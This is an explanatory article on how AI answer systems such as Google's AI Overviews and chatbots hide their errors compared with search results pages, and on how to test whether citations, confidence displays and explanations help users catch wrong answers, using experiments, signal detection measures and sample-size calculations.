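# Making errors in AI-generated answers visible to users: retrieval, citations, confidence displays and abstention

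## How search results showed failure and generated answers hide it

Answer systems reply to questions with generated text. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the AI summary that Google places above its search results. All of them sometimes give wrong answers, which usually have the same confident tone and layout as right ones. To make errors visible, some products cite their sources, some display a confidence level, and some decline to answer when the evidence is weak. How much these features help depends on how people use them. They may help people reject wrong answers, or they may only make people more willing to accept whatever they read.

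For about twenty-five years before AI-generated answers, most people looked things up with a search engine, which returned a page of links. That page contained many failure signals, which are features visible to the user that differ, on average, between right and wrong results. Most of these signals were by-products of how search engines work rather than deliberate warnings.

### Retrieval and generation

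Retrieval means finding existing documents that match a query, and it is what a search engine does. Before any query arrives, the engine copies pages from the web and builds an index, a table that lists the pages containing each word. For each query, it collects the pages that contain the query's words (or words close to them in meaning), scores them for relevance and quality, and lists the best ones in order. Nearly everything the user reads in that list is text that somebody has already published. If the index holds nothing suitable, the user sees a poor list or an empty one.

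A language model performs generation: it writes new text word by word. (Strictly the unit is a token, which may be a piece of a word.) In training, the model adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. In use, it takes the question together with the words written so far and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply w₁ … wₙ to a question q is the product of these steps:

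P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

At every step, the probabilities of the possible next words add up to 1, so there is always a word to pick. The procedure has no equivalent of a search engine's empty result list.

When a user asks for the year of an obscure treaty, the model assigns probabilities to possible years. If the training text mentioned the treaty often, one year receives most of the probability. If the text hardly mentioned it, the probability spreads over many years, and the software still picks one. The sentence around the date is equally fluent in both cases because the model was trained on thousands of sentences of that form. Only the spread of the probabilities distinguishes the two cases, and ordinary products do not show it.

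A model can write "I don't know", but it does so only where training or instructions have made those words likely. Many current products combine search and generation by retrieving documents first and having the model answer from them, which engineers call grounding. This gives the model better material, but it still generates the answer, and the prose reads just as well when the documents are poor.

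### What a results page exposed

A search results page listed each source separately, with its own title, web address and often a date, so a reader could see that one figure came from a national library and another from an unfamiliar site. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) counts source names among the cues that traditional search gives and language-model search mostly lacks. Another cue it identifies is whether the sources agree, which users can see when several appear on one screen. A reader comparing the heights that four sites give for a mountain can be reassured if they match or look further if they differ, without opening any of the sites.

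The excerpts under each title also helped users recognize a bad match. A search engine shows the passage where it found the query words, usually with those words in bold. In a bad match, the bold words were far apart or belonged to different topics, or some were missing. Under certain results, Google has long listed the query words that the page lacks. Dates could also reveal a failed search. If a search for this year's tax threshold returned only pages from three years ago, users could see that it had not found the answer.

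A search could also fail outright and return a message that it had matched no documents. This message became rare as the web grew, and a page of loosely related links took its place. In August 2022 Google began showing the notice "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search" when its systems had low confidence in the results as a whole. The results stayed visible below the notice, which included tips such as checking the source and trying new search terms. Google said the notice did not mean that any particular result was bad.

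Spatharioti and colleagues also note that search left readers to click through several pages, find the relevant passage in each, break complicated questions into simple ones and put the pieces together. An answer system does this work for them, which is the main reason people like it. But readers who had to compare five pages noticed when the pages disagreed. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a shift from navigation, where users choose among listed sources, to synthesis, where they read a single answer "delivered in one voice".

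### A saying that nobody had ever said

In April 2025 a user searched Google for the meaning of "you can't lick a badger twice". The question had no true answer because the saying was invented.

With retrieval alone, the search engine would probably have found no pages containing the phrase and returned pages that share some of its words, perhaps an article on badgers, a veterinary page about licking, and a dictionary of proverbs. The excerpts would have shown "badger" in one place and "meaning" in another, with no entry explaining the saying. Even a reader who knew nothing about English folklore could have concluded that the saying wasn't real, or at least doubted that it was in common use.

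Google's AI summary instead explained the phrase as meaning that you can't trick someone again once they have fallen for a trick, according to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*. That is probably what the phrase would mean if people used it. The question implied that the saying was real, and the training text is full of explanations of sayings, so an explanation was the likely continuation. Android Authority tried other made-up sayings and got equally confident summaries. The software developer Simon Willison made up "a swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got a short paragraph about the limits of good intentions.

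Google's reply to the press treats search results and AI summaries as one kind of output. The company told Android Authority that when a search is nonsensical or based on a false premise, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available. It said that this holds for Search overall, and that in some cases Search also shows an AI summary to give helpful context. This may accurately describe how the systems work, but the same shortage of content looks different to users depending on whether they see a list of pages about badgers or a fluent definition.

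*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) collected evaluators' comments on chatbot replies and found that when no answer existed, the chatbots always offered alternatives on the same topic. For one prompt, evaluators were dissatisfied with the alternatives, some because the events fell in the wrong months and others because the references seemed irrelevant, but not every evaluator noticed the problem. The study cautiously suggests that credible references on a related subject can lead a reader to believe something false. A search engine also returns related material when it has nothing better, but it leaves the reader to decide whether that material answers the question.

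### From featured snippets to AI Mode

The list of links became less prominent in stages, starting before search engines generated text. In 2014 Google introduced featured snippets, boxes at the top of the page that show a passage from one result, with its source. A person had written the passage, and the ordinary list remained below. But Google now placed one source above the others and presented its words as the answer.

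Snippets sometimes gave badly wrong answers without warning. IFLScience reports that the query "Who is king of the united states" once produced "Barack Obama", and that a question about whether Obama was planning a coup brought up a passage saying that he might be. When asked when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, the service used to respond with "1865", which Hern (2022), in *‘Data Void'*, called the right date with the wrong assassin. In the August 2022 update, Google said it had trained its systems to detect such false premises better and had reduced snippets in these cases by 40%. It also began checking the large-type phrase above a snippet against other high-quality sources, in effect automating a comparison that readers used to make themselves.

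OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, in November 2022, and it originally gave no list. Microsoft made its language-model search generally available by May 2023. Spatharioti and colleagues note that by the end of that year, the two search engines that together held over 90% of the market both offered such a tool for free.

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, generated summaries shown above search results, to all users in the United States. Within days people were sharing absurd examples, the best known being a reply to "How many rocks should I eat?" Google's explanation, *AI Overviews*, attributed that reply to a data void, a topic on which the web has little good content. Almost nobody had asked the question before, and the summary linked to one of the few pages that addressed it, a satirical piece republished on the website of a geological software provider.

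A plain list of results might not have saved the reader from the error here, since a geological firm's site looks like a respectable source on rocks. But it would have kept the joke's original wording, and the tone might have given it away. Google maintained in the same post that the summaries generally do not "hallucinate", because they show only information that top web results back up, and that in its tests they were about as accurate as featured snippets. That comparison covers how often the two are wrong, but not how easily a reader can tell when they are.

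AI Mode followed in 2025. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a search interface that answers with generated prose instead of a ranked list. AI Mode splits the request into many related searches, writes one response with supporting links and accepts follow-up questions.

During 2026 Google made generated answers more prominent in its search engine. In May it replaced its search box with one that expands for longer queries and accepts pictures and files, part of what GBH (2026), the Boston public broadcaster, described as a merger of AI and traditional web search. AI Mode did not become the default, but one search consultant told PPC Land that follow-up questions lead users into it, and that she "didn't have to click on any of these websites". By the end of August some summaries on desktop opened at full length, where users had previously had to click "Show more" (Kerns, 2026,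 *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*). In November the full-length format reached all definition searches, which include the badger question (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*). The same month Google turned the AI Mode button on its home page into a switch between the two interfaces. *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026) compared the change with a new design from Yahoo.

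The models have improved over the same period. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that AI Mode has run by default on Gemini 4 Hydrogen since November 2026, and that the model also handles the hardest questions in AI Overviews. Google's separate chatbot app passed a billion monthly users in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

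Search engines still return lists of links. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in the analytics firm Similarweb's October data, as Goodwin (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google from a location in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. A summary appeared for 13.7% of all the queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. So a person who types two or three keywords still mostly gets a list, while a person who asks a question mostly gets a summary with the list underneath. Xu and colleagues suspect that less experienced searchers ask more full questions and therefore see more generated text, which would expose the least practised readers to the output that is hardest to judge.

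The summaries also include links, and in October Google announced clearer ones with more context about sources (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*). These links are chosen differently from the entries in a results list. According to new Google documentation quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), the system checks the ranked results for relevance and passes excerpts to the model. The model may run further searches, writes the response from what it has found, and then links to pages that support the response. Links chosen this way are unlikely to include a page that disagrees. Readers also can't treat the ordinary results below the summary as its evidence, because 29.8% of the domains that the summaries cited in Xu and colleagues' data did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

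A missing summary is not a reliable sign of failure. Google says it shows summaries only where it has high confidence in their quality, but summaries are missing for many other reasons too. Most keyword queries never trigger one, and Xu and colleagues found markedly lower rates on politically sensitive topics. For seven queries, they found the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search" in the page's code, inside an element that users could not see. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users cannot turn AI Overviews off, but after a search they can select a Web filter that leaves only text links, which partly restores the old results page.

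### Readers' own habits

Search results pages made errors easier to detect, but only for users who examined the results, and users often did not. Pan and colleagues (2007), in *In Google We Trust*, tracked students' eye movements as they used Google, and secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. The students still favoured the links near the top, even when the excerpts there were less relevant to the task, so they relied partly on the ranking to judge relevance. A visibly poor match in the first entry would not have stopped a reader who clicked it by reflex, and the history of snippets suggests that many people read no further than the snippet box.

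Generated text poses a further difficulty for readers because people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance and the easy-to-read ones true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Psychologists explain the result by processing fluency, the feeling of ease in taking something in, which people mistake for a property of the statement.

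In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposes that people rely on fluency to judge truth because the two usually go together in ordinary life. People have heard true things more often than any particular false thing, so true things feel familiar. Unkelbach gave participants a training phase in which the easy statements were mostly false, and afterwards they tended to judge easy statements false. People therefore learn to use fluency as a cue, and with feedback they can learn to interpret it the opposite way.

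Users of an answer system seldom get such feedback, because nobody marks the wrong replies for them. Right and wrong replies are also almost equally fluent, so users can't learn to tell them apart by fluency. The colour experiments varied the look of one-line statements. It is plausible that a paragraph's organisation affects readers in the same way as legibility, but these experiments do not establish that.

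### Ninety people choosing cars

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of tool is the first experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, run in the spring of 2023. They recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant played the owner of an urban delivery business and chose between two SUVs in each of five tasks. The correct choice was the SUV with the higher ratio of cargo space to total length, with cargo space measured behind the driver's seat and all other seats folded down.

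The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two tools. The first was a search engine that used Microsoft's Bing and returned links with descriptions. The second sent each query to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and displayed the reply as text. It could not hold a conversation, which kept the two conditions similar. The researchers set it to always return the same reply to the same query and gave the model hidden instructions to show its work. Participants had to search between one and ten times per task.

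The first four tasks involved popular vehicles on which GPT-3.5 was reliable. The fifth, which was the same for everyone, included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up instead of down, so the roomier vehicle appeared to be the smaller one. This kind of error is hard to see because the number is a real measurement of the right car, and the arithmetic based on it may be correct.

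| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct decisions, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct decisions, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the overall experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the four easy tasks, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, so people decided about as well with the language model, in half the time. On the fifth task, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, even in a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy are 76% to 98% with the search engine and 34% to 61% with the model.

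All 51 people who used the GPT-3.5 tool on that task made the choice its replies supported. Thirty asked a single question; 23 of them got a wrong reply and chose the wrong car, and seven got a right reply and chose the right one. Ten asked two questions, after which six chose correctly and four incorrectly. The remaining 11 asked four or more simpler questions, received accurate replies and all chose correctly. Most of those whose single question got a wrong reply had pasted in the task's central question, while those who got a right reply had tended to put it in their own words. Rewording the question might well have exposed the error, but nobody who received a wrong reply tried this or checked a single measurement. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer overreliance.

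At the end, both groups rated the reliability of their results, mostly at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference between them (p = 0.91). Spatharioti and colleagues conclude that the people who saw false information were unaware of it. The rating alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because participants gave it once, after five tasks, and a tool that was right on four of them arguably deserves a decent mark. The lack of follow-up questions is stronger evidence. Some participants rated the tool lower and complained that it gave no sources to check.

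The setting favoured a large effect in two ways. The researchers picked the fifth task because the model failed on it, so the 47% figure does not measure how often such tools mislead people in general. They also put it last, after four sound replies had given participants good reason to trust the tool. This order is fairly realistic, since a product that is usually right builds up the same trust. The tool was also more basic than today's products and showed no links. The same team later tested coloured highlighting as a remedy.

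GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and a current one would probably get the 4Runner right. But users given plain, well-written text acted on it whether it was right or wrong, and reported being equally satisfied that it was reliable. That finding still applies, because a better model makes wrong answers less frequent without giving users a new way to recognise them.

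## How to test whether a display reveals errors or only reassures

An answer system can add links to its text, a confidence percentage, a coloured highlight on doubtful words or a note that the evidence is thin. Any of these might have warned the people choosing cars that the 4Runner's cargo figure was wrong, but might equally have made the figure look better supported. A useful test has to record what people do with wrong answers and, separately, with right ones. Asking users what they think of a display isn't enough, because the two groups in the car experiment rated their results about equally reliable, although only one group had been misled.

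### Trust and reliance

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, encountered this problem with autopilots and industrial controllers. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite failures: misuse, in which operators rely on automation so heavily that they stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions, and disuse, in which they neglect automation that would have helped. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

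Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and someone reading an AI summary while waiting in a queue may distrust it but use it anyway, because checking would take longer than the question is worth.

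Average trust also doesn't measure resolution, which matters most for spotting errors. Lee and See define resolution as how closely a person's trust follows changes in what the system can do. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of its answers right, and a user has 90% trust in every answer. The user's trust is correct on average, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to reject. A display that reveals errors has to make users trust right answers more than wrong ones.

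A survey of how much people trust a display can miss its effect on what they do. In an experiment at Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. One group could open the full article, another saw three paragraphs retrieved from it, and another read an explanation written by a language model. All three groups trusted their supporting material about equally, at 5.5 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale, and this trust had no detectable correlation with how often they accepted answers. Yet the group with the explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for the full article and 64.7% for the paragraphs. Acceptance did correlate with trust in the AI that had produced the answers (0.57), although people may have reported more trust because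 they had just accepted so many answers.

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, sorts reliance into four outcomes. The table also gives each outcome's name in a test of error detection.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance (a false alarm) |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance (a miss) | Error caught (a hit) |

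The researchers Fok and Weld, cited by Passi and colleagues, raise a serious objection to grading people this way. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time is advised by an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the advice is plainly sensible, but on the one occasion when the AI is wrong, the table counts it as overreliance. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person followed a good policy, given how well each party could be expected to do, and Passi and colleagues think this suits generative AI better. Testing a display still requires the outcomes, because a display is meant to tell users something about a particular answer that the AI's average accuracy doesn't. Whether a policy of accepting is sensible depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do, and the analysis can include both.

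Generated answers are also difficult to test because they are often partly right. A reply may contain eight true sentences and one false date. A tester can record whether users accept each claim, or set a task whose result depends on the false claim, as the car task depended on cargo space.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan. When users check answers, the target is a wrong answer. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that users reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers they reject.

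Signal detection theory assumes that each answer leaves the reader with some doubt. It models the doubt caused by right and wrong answers as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with wrong answers causing more doubt on average. The reader rejects an answer when the doubt passes a threshold. A display can change the distance between the curves, which measures how well the reader tells right answers from wrong ones (discrimination, or d′, pronounced "d prime"), and the position of the threshold, which measures readiness to accept answers (c).

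d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate z, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a tutorial that gives the formulas.

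If d′ is 0, users reject right and wrong answers equally often. If d′ is 1 and the threshold is midway between the curves, they judge 69% of each kind correctly. A higher c means users need more doubt before they reject an answer, so they accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

Take an invented test with 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
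|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 80 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Display A | 90 | 65 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Display B | 80 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.08 |

Display A reassures its users, who accept ten more right answers and fifteen more wrong ones. Almost all of the change is in c. If A had left d′ unchanged, users who rejected ten right answers would have rejected 33 wrong ones instead of the 35 they did reject. With so few answers, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so A's gain of 0.06 could easily be chance.

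Display B reveals errors, because its users catch 50% more wrong answers without rejecting any more right ones. If they rejected only ten right answers, as users of A do, the theory predicts that they would still catch 59 wrong answers, compared with 35 for users of A. Higher discrimination improves the trade-off between catching wrong answers and keeping right ones, whatever threshold users adopt.

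The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. For example, all 23 people who asked the GPT-3.5 tool a single question and got a wrong reply acted on it, so the hit rate was zero. Researchers usually move such rates slightly inwards, for instance by adding half a case to the count and one case to the total, but with small numbers this can produce nonsense. None of the seven people whose single question got a right reply rejected it either, so both raw rates were zero, yet the corrected rates give a d′ of −0.5, as if people preferred wrong answers. A study should therefore print the raw rates beside d′ and c.

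In real data, discrimination between right and wrong advice is often poor. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten data sets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4. In 16 further conditions the AI also explained its advice, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in d′ or c.

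These people leaned towards rejecting advice, while the people choosing cars accepted all of it. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A dermatologist can look at the skin lesion and form a view, whereas most people ask a chatbot because they don't have an answer. Some researchers collect an initial answer from each participant before showing the AI's, so they can count how often people abandon a correct view for a wrong one. That method suits doctors reading scans, but it is less natural in a test of question answering, where it leads participants to defend a guess when they would otherwise just look up the answer.

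### When one answer in twenty is wrong

In the invented test, half of the answers were wrong. Suppose the same three groups behave the same way with a product that is wrong 5% of the time. Of every 1,000 answers, 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 190 | 25 | 78.5% |
| Display A | 95 | 32.5 | 87.3% |
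| Display B | 190 | 12.5 | 79.8% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that users judge correctly, is now highest by a wide margin with display A, although users miss more errors with A than with no display. Right answers are so numerous that a small change in how people treat them outweighs a large change in how they treat errors. In the original test, which had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same behaviour gave an overall accuracy of 65% with no display, 62.5% with A and 77.5% with B. A company could therefore reverse the ranking of its designs just by changing the mix of right and wrong answers.

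A user who accepted every answer without reading it would score 95%, better than all three groups. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem in workplace tests that let job candidates use an AI assistant. It defines an "AI floor" as the success rate a candidate can reach with the least effort, by submitting the AI's own output. It also models checking tasks with signal detection theory. In a test of displays, users may score below the floor because they checked the answers and sometimes rejected a right one, not because they were careless.

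Counting errors by what they cost gives a better comparison. Let rejecting a right answer cost one unit, perhaps two minutes of unnecessary searching, and let accepting a wrong answer cost k units. The costs per 1,000 answers are then:

| | Formula | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 190 + 25k | 215 | 440 | 690 |
| Display A | 95 + 32.5k | 127.5 | 420 | 745 |
| Display B | 190 + 12.5k | 202.5 | 315 | 440 |

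If accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, display B becomes the better choice once k reaches 4.75, and A is worse than having no display once k exceeds about 12.7. k might be 1 or less for a question about a film's plot, but it is surely in the thousands for the dose of a child's medicine, where A would be dangerous. Because people will argue about k, a tester should either choose its value before seeing the results or report these break-even points and let readers supply their own value.

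The theory also gives the threshold that keeps the total cost lowest:

best c = ln[(share right × cost of rejecting a right answer) ÷ (share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer)] ÷ d′

If 5% of answers are wrong, d′ is 0.84, and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the best c is 3.5, which means accepting almost every answer. If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is 0. These figures illustrate Fok and Weld's point that readily accepting answers is reasonable when errors are rare and do little harm. A display that only reassures may then save people some effort, but it still doesn't help them find the errors, and the same product will usually answer both the film question and the medicine question.

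### Running the test

The tester needs to know which answers are wrong and to have enough of them to measure. Seeding errors, or deliberately including wrong answers in the test, meets both needs. Irons and colleagues had a language model write plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the correct ones in format and level of detail, because participants might otherwise have caught the errors by their style.

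A test of a confidence display needs errors that a model really made. If the system calculates confidence from the model's own word probabilities, an error that someone else wrote has no meaningful score. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) therefore used a model's replies to medical questions, four right and four wrong, and did not select them for how well the confidence figures matched the facts. Some wrong replies in such a set may well have high confidence, as they do in real products.

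The planted errors should also vary in how hard they are to notice, because almost any display will look good if it is tested only with glaring ones. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked a language model system's ratings of teaching videos, with wrong ratings planted among them. The experts caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

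A control group sees the same answers without the display. Comparing one group before and after a product change is weaker, because people also become more familiar with the product in the meantime. Adding a group that sees a meaningless version of the display can also help. Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, which is in Berger and colleagues' collection of data sets, included a condition with a randomly coloured heat map over the words. If a random display raises acceptance of the answers as much as the real one does, people are responding to the display's appearance.

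Participants should use the answer in a task, such as choosing a product or answering a question, preferably with a bonus for getting it right. Irons and colleagues instead asked people to mark each answer correct or incorrect. That suited their study, in which participants acted as data checkers, but it alerts people to the presence of errors and makes finding them the only task. Ordinary users would probably catch fewer. People's opinions of an answer can also differ from what they do with it. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed with planted errors much less than with correct outputs, but when they could revise their ratings, they changed 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

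The test should let people check answers without requiring them to. Villavicencio and colleagues gave people links and a web search tool, made both optional, and recorded their use along with agreement and confidence. They found that showing a confidence score for each step of the reasoning made people check less without making them agree with the AI more. A test that offered no means of checking could not have detected this drop in checking. Participants in an experiment may still check more than they would at home, so records of real use are also needed.

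A company deciding whether to launch a display should also keep every participant in the analysis, because it needs to know the display's effect on all users, including those who ignore it. Irons and colleagues dropped a participant's results for an article if the participant had not opened the supporting material often enough, and they replaced anyone who lost two or more articles this way. Their remaining data show what the material does for people who read it.

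Finally, a test has to report results for right and wrong answers separately. In the Irons experiment, overall accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the retrieved paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanations, differences that could be due to chance. But because 30% of the answers were wrong on average, one can estimate the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers from each group's averages. The estimated share of wrong answers accepted is 0.5 + (acceptance − accuracy) ÷ 0.6.

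| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | 1.15 |

People with the explanations accepted well over twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. The two groups told right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but the explanation group was far readier to accept answers, much as with the invented display A. These figures are rough estimates from averages, especially the d′ for the explanation group, which rejected very few right answers. Irons and colleagues did test detection of wrong answers directly, and found it clearly worst in the explanation group.

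The design may have made the explanations more reassuring than necessary. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, and told participants that a different AI would check it. Explanations from a model that had actually looked for errors might have produced a different result.

### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose that users accept 50% of wrong answers without a display, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 40%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of judgments of wrong answers in each group:

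n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.4, n is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 384. Judgments of right answers don't count towards this number, but the tester also needs enough of them to see whether people have started rejecting right answers.

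The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person are correlated because a trusting person tends to accept every answer. To allow for this, the tester multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of wrong answers each person judges and r is the correlation between two judgments by the same person, which a pilot study can estimate. With eight wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7, and each group needs about 653 judgments from 82 people. With a correlation of 0.3, each group needs 149 people.

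Results depend on which questions are used as well as who answers them. If everyone sees the same four wrong answers, one unusually obvious error can decide the result, and recruiting more participants doesn't fix this. The car experiment had only one wrong case. It is better to prepare dozens of wrong answers, give each person a random selection, and use a statistical model that allows for differences between questions.

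Many published experiments fall short of these numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 participants in four conditions, or about 48 people and 192 judgments of wrong answers per condition. Even if all those judgments were independent, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 14 percentage points from 50%. They found no reliable gain in accuracy from any of their displays and suggested that the questions may have been too hard, but the sample was too small to rule out a worthwhile gain.

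### When errors are rare

Half of the replies in that experiment were wrong, as were 30% of the answers in the Irons experiment and about a quarter of the outputs in *EduPanel*. Few people would keep using a product that failed this often on ordinary questions. Researchers include many errors because each one yields data, but the frequency of errors may change how well people spot them.

The best evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an image of a suitcase. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among those who also miss more targets when targets are rare, so expertise doesn't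 remove the effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. This willingness, measured by c, shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, where researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The change in d′, which measures the ability to tell targets from non-targets, was 0.13 and could be due to chance. People can apparently still tell the difference when errors are rare, but they demand more evidence before they act on it. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than 1.8. Attention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of these misses to mind wandering.

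Chatbot users seldom learn whether they judged an answer correctly, which complicates the comparison with these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When people sort items into categories without feedback, the shift can even reverse, so that they include more borderline items in a category as it becomes rarer. By analogy, users might grow suspicious of trivial flaws as their chatbot becomes more reliable.

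Even without feedback, though, people can miss many rare cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not, with no feedback in the main part of the experiment. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They had been told the proportion in advance, and knowing that cancer was rare may have been enough to make them miss it. Someone who has used a good chatbot for months similarly knows that its errors are rare.

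Having several people check doesn't solve the problem either, because a majority vote beats a single person only if each person is more likely than not to be right. With three independent voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. In the 10% condition, the students detected slightly less than half of the cancerous cells, and majority votes by groups of seven did worse than individuals.

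Experiments with text and with automated advice mostly show the same pattern. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports a large survey experiment, and a replication with incentives, in which people judged headlines in news feeds that were mostly true or mostly false. They made more and faster errors on whichever kind of headline was rarer. Headlines resemble generated answers more than suitcases do, and the result implies that people who mostly see true statements will accept more false ones as true.

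*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 193 people chose between uncrewed vehicles for simulated missions, with advice from a recommender that was correct on 65% or 90% of trials. Average trust was 2.3 out of 5 with the less reliable version and 3.1 with the more reliable one. Among people who saw a detailed account of the calculations, correct rejections of bad advice fell from 76% with the less reliable version to 65% with the more reliable one. They didn't fall among people who saw a simpler display, and there was no statistically reliable effect overall. The 90% version gave each person at most 12 faulty trials out of 120, so its rejection rates are noisy.

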